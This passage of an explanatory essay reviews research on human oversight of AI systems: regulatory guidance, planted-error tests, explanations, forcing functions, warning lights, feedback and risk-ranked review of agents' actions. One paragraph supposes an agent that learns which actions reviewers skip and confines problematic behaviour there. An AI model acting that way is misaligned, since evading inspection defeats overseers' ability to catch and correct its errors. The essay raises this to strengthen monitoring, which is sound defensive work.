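The argument about responsibility is the weakest of the three. It works if the responsible person is the manager who sets the caseload and can withdraw the system. If it is the clerk who has four seconds for each case, the law has mostly created another person who takes the blame for errors they had little chance to prevent.

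### What could a regulator ask for?

Current guidance focuses on the conditions for good oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* in 2025. It covers training and support for operators, explainable decisions, clear interfaces, and operators' expertise and intentions. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a guideline on putting Article 14 into practice. An organisation could meet every condition the EDPS lists and still not know how many errors its overseers catch.

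Several critics want regulators to demand evidence that human oversight works. Walter (2023) argued, while the AI Act was still a draft, that organisations should use human overseers only in cases where they have proved effective. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* makes the same argument after an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation and several rounds of practice. Green wants government agencies to publish their evidence and win public approval before they use an algorithm.

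A deployer could plant errors in ordinary work, at the normal caseload and without telling overseers which cases were tests, then report how many errors they caught and how many correct decisions they wrongly changed. The test wouldn't need a huge sample. If overseers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, their true rate would probably be between 50% and 69%. They could show that they catch at least 90% by catching 29 in a row, because overseers with a lower rate would do that less than 5% of the time. The planted errors would have to resemble the system's real ones, and the deployer would have to reverse any that overseers missed before they affected anyone.

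Planted errors can't reveal a bias spread thinly over many decisions that each look reasonable, so to find one a regulator needs data on outcomes. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recommend monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions, giving overseers data on their own performance and biases, and letting them record why they overrode the AI. A bank could compare the gap between men's and women's approval rates under the AI's recommendations alone with the gap after staff review. If the gap is as wide after review as before, the review isn't reducing it. A regulator could also ask how long staff spend on each case, and what happened to the last few employees who overrode the system.

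## What makes human checking work better?

If a firm plants errors in its AI agents' work and its staff miss half of them, it could make checks easier, make people think before they approve, warn them about doubtful outputs, train them, or send them fewer cases. Randomised experiments support some of these remedies, mostly for people judging one answer at a time, while others are still proposals.

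### Explanations

If an AI system explains its answer, a reviewer should be able to spot bad reasoning and reject the answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with people who judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from an American law-school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In earlier studies the AI had been much more accurate, so explanations could have raised people's scores just by persuading them to accept every answer.

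On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

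These two effects can easily cancel out. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, an explanation that makes people accept one more of every 100 right answers raises their accuracy by 0.84 percentage points. If it also makes them correct five fewer of every 100 wrong answers, their accuracy falls by 0.80 points.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. On this view, an explanation helps if checking it takes much less effort than doing the task. Reading an AI's argument about a passage of text takes roughly as much effort as answering the question oneself, so people often accept the AI's answer.

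In one experiment, 340 people were asked which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, and half of the participants also saw its path highlighted. In the largest mazes (50 squares by 50), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25, the path made no detectable difference. Further experiments found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when explanations were easier to follow and when right answers earned more money, whereas an employer who pays for speed gives people a reason to check less.

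Errors in the mazes were unusually easy to prove because every wrong path went through a wall. A language model's explanation of a wrong diagnosis may have no such visible flaw. For an agent's work, the closest equivalent to a highlighted path is probably a link to the exact figure on the page. But the redesigned displays of agents' logs made checking faster without helping people catch more errors.

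Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared three ways a language model can explain a diagnosis. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

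| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses they followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right, while a list of five diagnoses looked complete and discouraged them from considering others.

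The comparison with the list supports this explanation better than the comparison with the diagnosis alone does. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the diagnosis alone, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped them catch errors. They followed right diagnoses somewhat more often with the reasoning, and GPT-4 itself got one more case right when it reasoned step by step. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the diagnosis alone remained after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. It disappeared when they kept only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, though this also removed cases where the format could have mattered most. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

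### Thinking before approving

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer. It might require them to record their own answer first, make them wait, or hide the AI's answer until they ask for it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people accepted significantly fewer wrong AI answers with these designs than with explanations alone.

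People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a firm that chooses its interface by a satisfaction survey could easily pick the one that lets the most errors through. The forecasting experiments showed that people like being able to correct a system, but they don't necessarily like having to think about every answer. The designs also helped people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy mental effort, more than they helped others, so the people who most need a push to think may gain least.

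According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs also made people accept fewer right answers. Suppose that deciding first raises the share of AI errors a reviewer catches from 40% to 50%, but also makes her wrongly change 2 more of every 100 right answers. She then leaves fewer errors overall only if the AI is wrong more than a sixth of the time. If the AI is wrong less often than that, a firm would want to have reviewers decide first only in cases where missing an error is much worse than wrongly changing a right answer.

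The order in which doctors see information also matters. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which clinicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them early and hardly helped once doctors had a hypothesis. The two findings are compatible if early advice influences doctors more, which would improve or worsen their diagnoses depending on whether the advice is right.

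Deciding first takes a lot of work when the reviewer is checking an agent. A clerk who works out the right account for every invoice before seeing the agent's choice has done most of the job herself. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a less demanding method for high-stakes moments, where the system shows the reviewer a question, such as what assumption her approval rests on. A specific question may work better than a general reminder. In Skitka's flight simulator, showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no significant difference.

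### Warning lights

A firm can also tell reviewers which outputs to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had trained in using AI (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, preprint, June 2026). The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the recommendations.

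Half of the doctors saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other half also saw its accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a coloured light for each case. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning on average (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 15 points per case.

The ratings behind the light came from three language models, which the plan registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences lists as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 was not independent of ChatGPT, which wrote the recommendations. The light was red if the models' average confidence in a recommendation was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. This cautious rule gives little false reassurance, but users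 may learn to ignore orange if they see it in nearly every case.

The trial tested the accuracy figure and the case-by-case signals together, so we can't tell which of them helped. The light could point to the flawed recommendations, while the accuracy figure was the same for every case and could only make doctors more sceptical in general. The doctors' training clearly left room for improvement, as it had in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Neither trial had a group without AI, so we don't know whether doctors with the warnings did better on the flawed cases than they would have alone.

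The light may also do worse with naturally occurring errors. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, and the three rating models might spot these easily because they wouldn't have made the same mistakes. A natural error could come from a weakness that all three models share, and then they might all rate it highly. When the models do recognise a bad recommendation, a hospital might do better to replace it automatically before a doctor sees it, but the trial didn't compare the light with that option.

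### When the warning is wrong

A warning system changes how people treat the cases it doesn't mark. Suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and catches 40% of the errors without warnings. With warnings, she checks the marked cases more carefully and the rest less carefully, so she catches 70% of the marked errors and 10% of the others.

If the light marks 80 of the 100 errors, she catches 58 (56 marked and 2 unmarked). If it marks only 40, she catches 34 (28 marked and 6 unmarked), fewer than she caught without the light. With these numbers, the light helps only if it marks more than half of the errors. A similar problem appeared among British breast-screening readers, who found far fewer of the cancers that an AI failed to mark when they had its prompts than when they didn't.

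False alarms become a bigger problem as the AI improves. Suppose a warning light marks 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, it marks 80 wrong ones and 90 right ones, so almost half of the warnings are correct. If only 10 are wrong, it marks 8 wrong ones and 99 right ones, so about 93% of the warnings are false. A doctor who takes every warning seriously will then spend most of her effort on good recommendations and may wrongly change some of them.

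People who are correctly warned that an AI may be wrong can still fail to find the right answer. Bansal and colleagues tried adding an explanation for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't rise significantly. They may have known to doubt the AI's answer without knowing the right one.

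*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that the uncertainty of language models is still harder to measure reliably than that of older predictive systems. A firm should therefore test a warning system on its own past errors before staff depend on it.

### Feedback and planted errors

Berger and colleagues' reanalysis suggested that people use an AI and its explanations better when they find out whether the AI was right. Most studies with such feedback reported only an average over the whole session. In three studies with data on each case, participants learned over time to follow a better-performing AI if they had informative cues about the cases, but not otherwise.

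Feedback doesn't guarantee that explanations will help. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants who worked with the AI learned after every answer whether they were right. With or without explanations, they outperformed both the AI alone and unassisted people, but explanations didn't significantly improve their performance. Feedback may have contributed to the good joint results, but everyone working with the AI received it, so the experiment can't show how much.

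At work, someone has to establish the right answer before checkers can get feedback. An accounts department could have an auditor recheck a small sample of invoices and, within a day or two, show clerks what they missed. If the results arrive months later, clerks will probably have forgotten why they approved the invoices.

Planted errors make feedback easier to give because the firm already knows the answers. In airport baggage screening, software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and screeners find out straight away whether they spotted them. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in agents' work in the same way, and suggest that when a checker misses one, it could trigger a break, a change of task or more training.

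Planted errors might improve checking as well as measure it, because they make errors less rare. Suppose an agent makes 10 errors in 1,000 entries and the firm adds 40 entries with planted errors. The clerk now checks 1,040 entries, 50 of which are wrong. If she considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, then by the rule for rare targets she should report an error when what she sees is at least about 20 times as likely in a wrong entry as in a correct one. Without the planted errors, that threshold would be 99 times. She will catch more subtle errors, including real ones, but she will also question more correct entries.

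The 40 extra entries add 4% to her workload. If the test errors don't resemble the agent's real ones, she may also learn to spot the tests without getting better at catching real errors. One burst of tests probably won't be enough, since a visible failure didn't generally make programmers check an agent's next piece of work more closely. Using planted errors to improve the checking of agents' work is still a proposal. A firm could test it by planting errors for some teams and comparing how many real errors auditors later find in each team's work.

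### Training, rotation and breaks

Training seems to reduce only some kinds of error. In Skitka's simulator, it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Training on the errors a particular agent makes, with examples from the firm's own records, may work better than a general course, but researchers would need to compare the two.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose regular breaks, shifts, rotation between tasks, and practice at doing the work without AI. The reasoning is plausible, since people's watchfulness declined over time in Mackworth's experiments. But a firm can't learn from those experiments how often people who review an agent's code should rotate, or whether rotation does more good than harm. A reviewer who moves to an unfamiliar system lacks the knowledge that would help her find its errors.

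Mitchell and colleagues also propose monitoring the reviewers, for example by tracking whether they spend less time on each case while approving just as many. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being useful once people have a reason to manipulate it. A clerk who knows that her manager times her reviews can leave an invoice open while she reads her email. The number of planted errors she catches is harder to manipulate, unless she learns to recognise which errors are planted.

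They also want firms to stop rewarding volume and to bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. The maze experiment on payment supports the first idea. The second is standard practice in accounting, where the employee who requests a payment usually can't authorise it. But users of AI agents routinely approve actions they want finished.

### Which actions should reach a person?

All these remedies take attention, so reviewers may catch more errors if the firm sends them fewer actions. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, five of them wrong, and a reviewer has 100 minutes. If she spends a minute on each action and catches 20% of the errors, she catches one. If she instead spends ten minutes on each of the ten riskiest actions and catches 80% of the errors among them, her total depends on how many of the five errors the firm's risk ranking placed in those ten.

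With a good ranking that puts four of the five errors among the ten, she catches 3.2 on average, more than three times as many as in 100 hurried reviews. With a ranking no better than chance, the ten contain half an error on average and she catches 0.4, so she would do better to hurry through all 100. In general, let *s* be the share of errors that the ranking puts in front of her, *c* the share of those that she catches in a careful review, and *h* the share that she would catch in a hurried review of everything. Selective review catches more errors if

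*s* > *h*/*c*,

which here is 25%.

A good ranking also makes errors more common among the cases she sees. Four of her ten cases are wrong, compared with five in 100 before, so she has more reason to keep looking.

Even a simple ranking of answers by the AI's confidence can help people decide which to check. In Bansal and colleagues' data, seven of the AI's eight errors in each set of 50 beer or book reviews were among the 25 answers it was least confident in, so a person could have caught those seven by checking only half the answers. But the reviews were short and the confidence score had been carefully adjusted. An agent that changes 20 files may not give a comparable score.

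Actions should be ranked for human checking by expected loss, which is the chance of an error multiplied by its cost, rather than by the chance of error alone. If an agent has a 5% chance of charging stationery to the wrong account, which costs 20 euros to fix, the expected loss is one euro. If it has a 0.1% chance of deleting records that would cost 100,000 euros to restore, the expected loss is 100 euros. A person should check the deletion first, even though the agent is much more likely to get it right. A firm can do much of this with a fixed list of irreversible actions that always need approval, which is one form of what Mitchell and colleagues call bounded autonomy.

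If people review only the highest-ranked actions, they miss any errors in the rest. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict which actions people are unlikely to inspect could confine its problematic behaviour to those. The ranking could then be worse than chance at finding the actions that matter most. A firm should therefore also review some low-ranked actions at random to test whether the ranking still works.

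Agents can also stop and ask their supervisors. When OpenAI's browser agent did this on manipulative websites, its supervisors usually avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone. But an agent that asks only when its confidence is low has the same weakness as the warning light, because it won't ask about errors it makes with high confidence. Ibrahim and colleagues report that added friction and selective delegation influence how people rely on agents over many steps, but the effect isn't always an improvement. They cite the experiment in which neither editing an agent's plans nor correcting its actions significantly raised the overall success rate.

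The table compares the remedies. Most of the measured effects come from judgements of single answers, so their size may differ for agents' work.

| Remedy | Evidence of effect | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that are quick to check | People accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the hardest mazes | Wrong explanations must look wrong |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Accuracy 12.2 points higher than without AI | No fewer wrong diagnoses followed than with a bare diagnosis |
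| Deciding first, or waiting | People accepted fewer wrong answers | Users dislike it and accept fewer right answers |
| Accuracy figure with warning light | Scores 7.6 points higher | People may relax when the light misses an error |
| Feedback | Better joint results, but only a correlation | Somebody must establish the right answer |
| Training about automation errors | Fewer wrong instructions followed, but just as many events missed | Staff time |
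| Planted errors | Measure how many errors people catch; a proposal for agents' work | Extra cases, and missed tests must do no harm |
| Rotation, breaks and practice without AI | Proposals, with indirect support | Staff time and loss of familiarity |
| Review of risky actions only | Depends on the ranking; 3.2 errors caught instead of 1 in the example | Other errors go through unseen |
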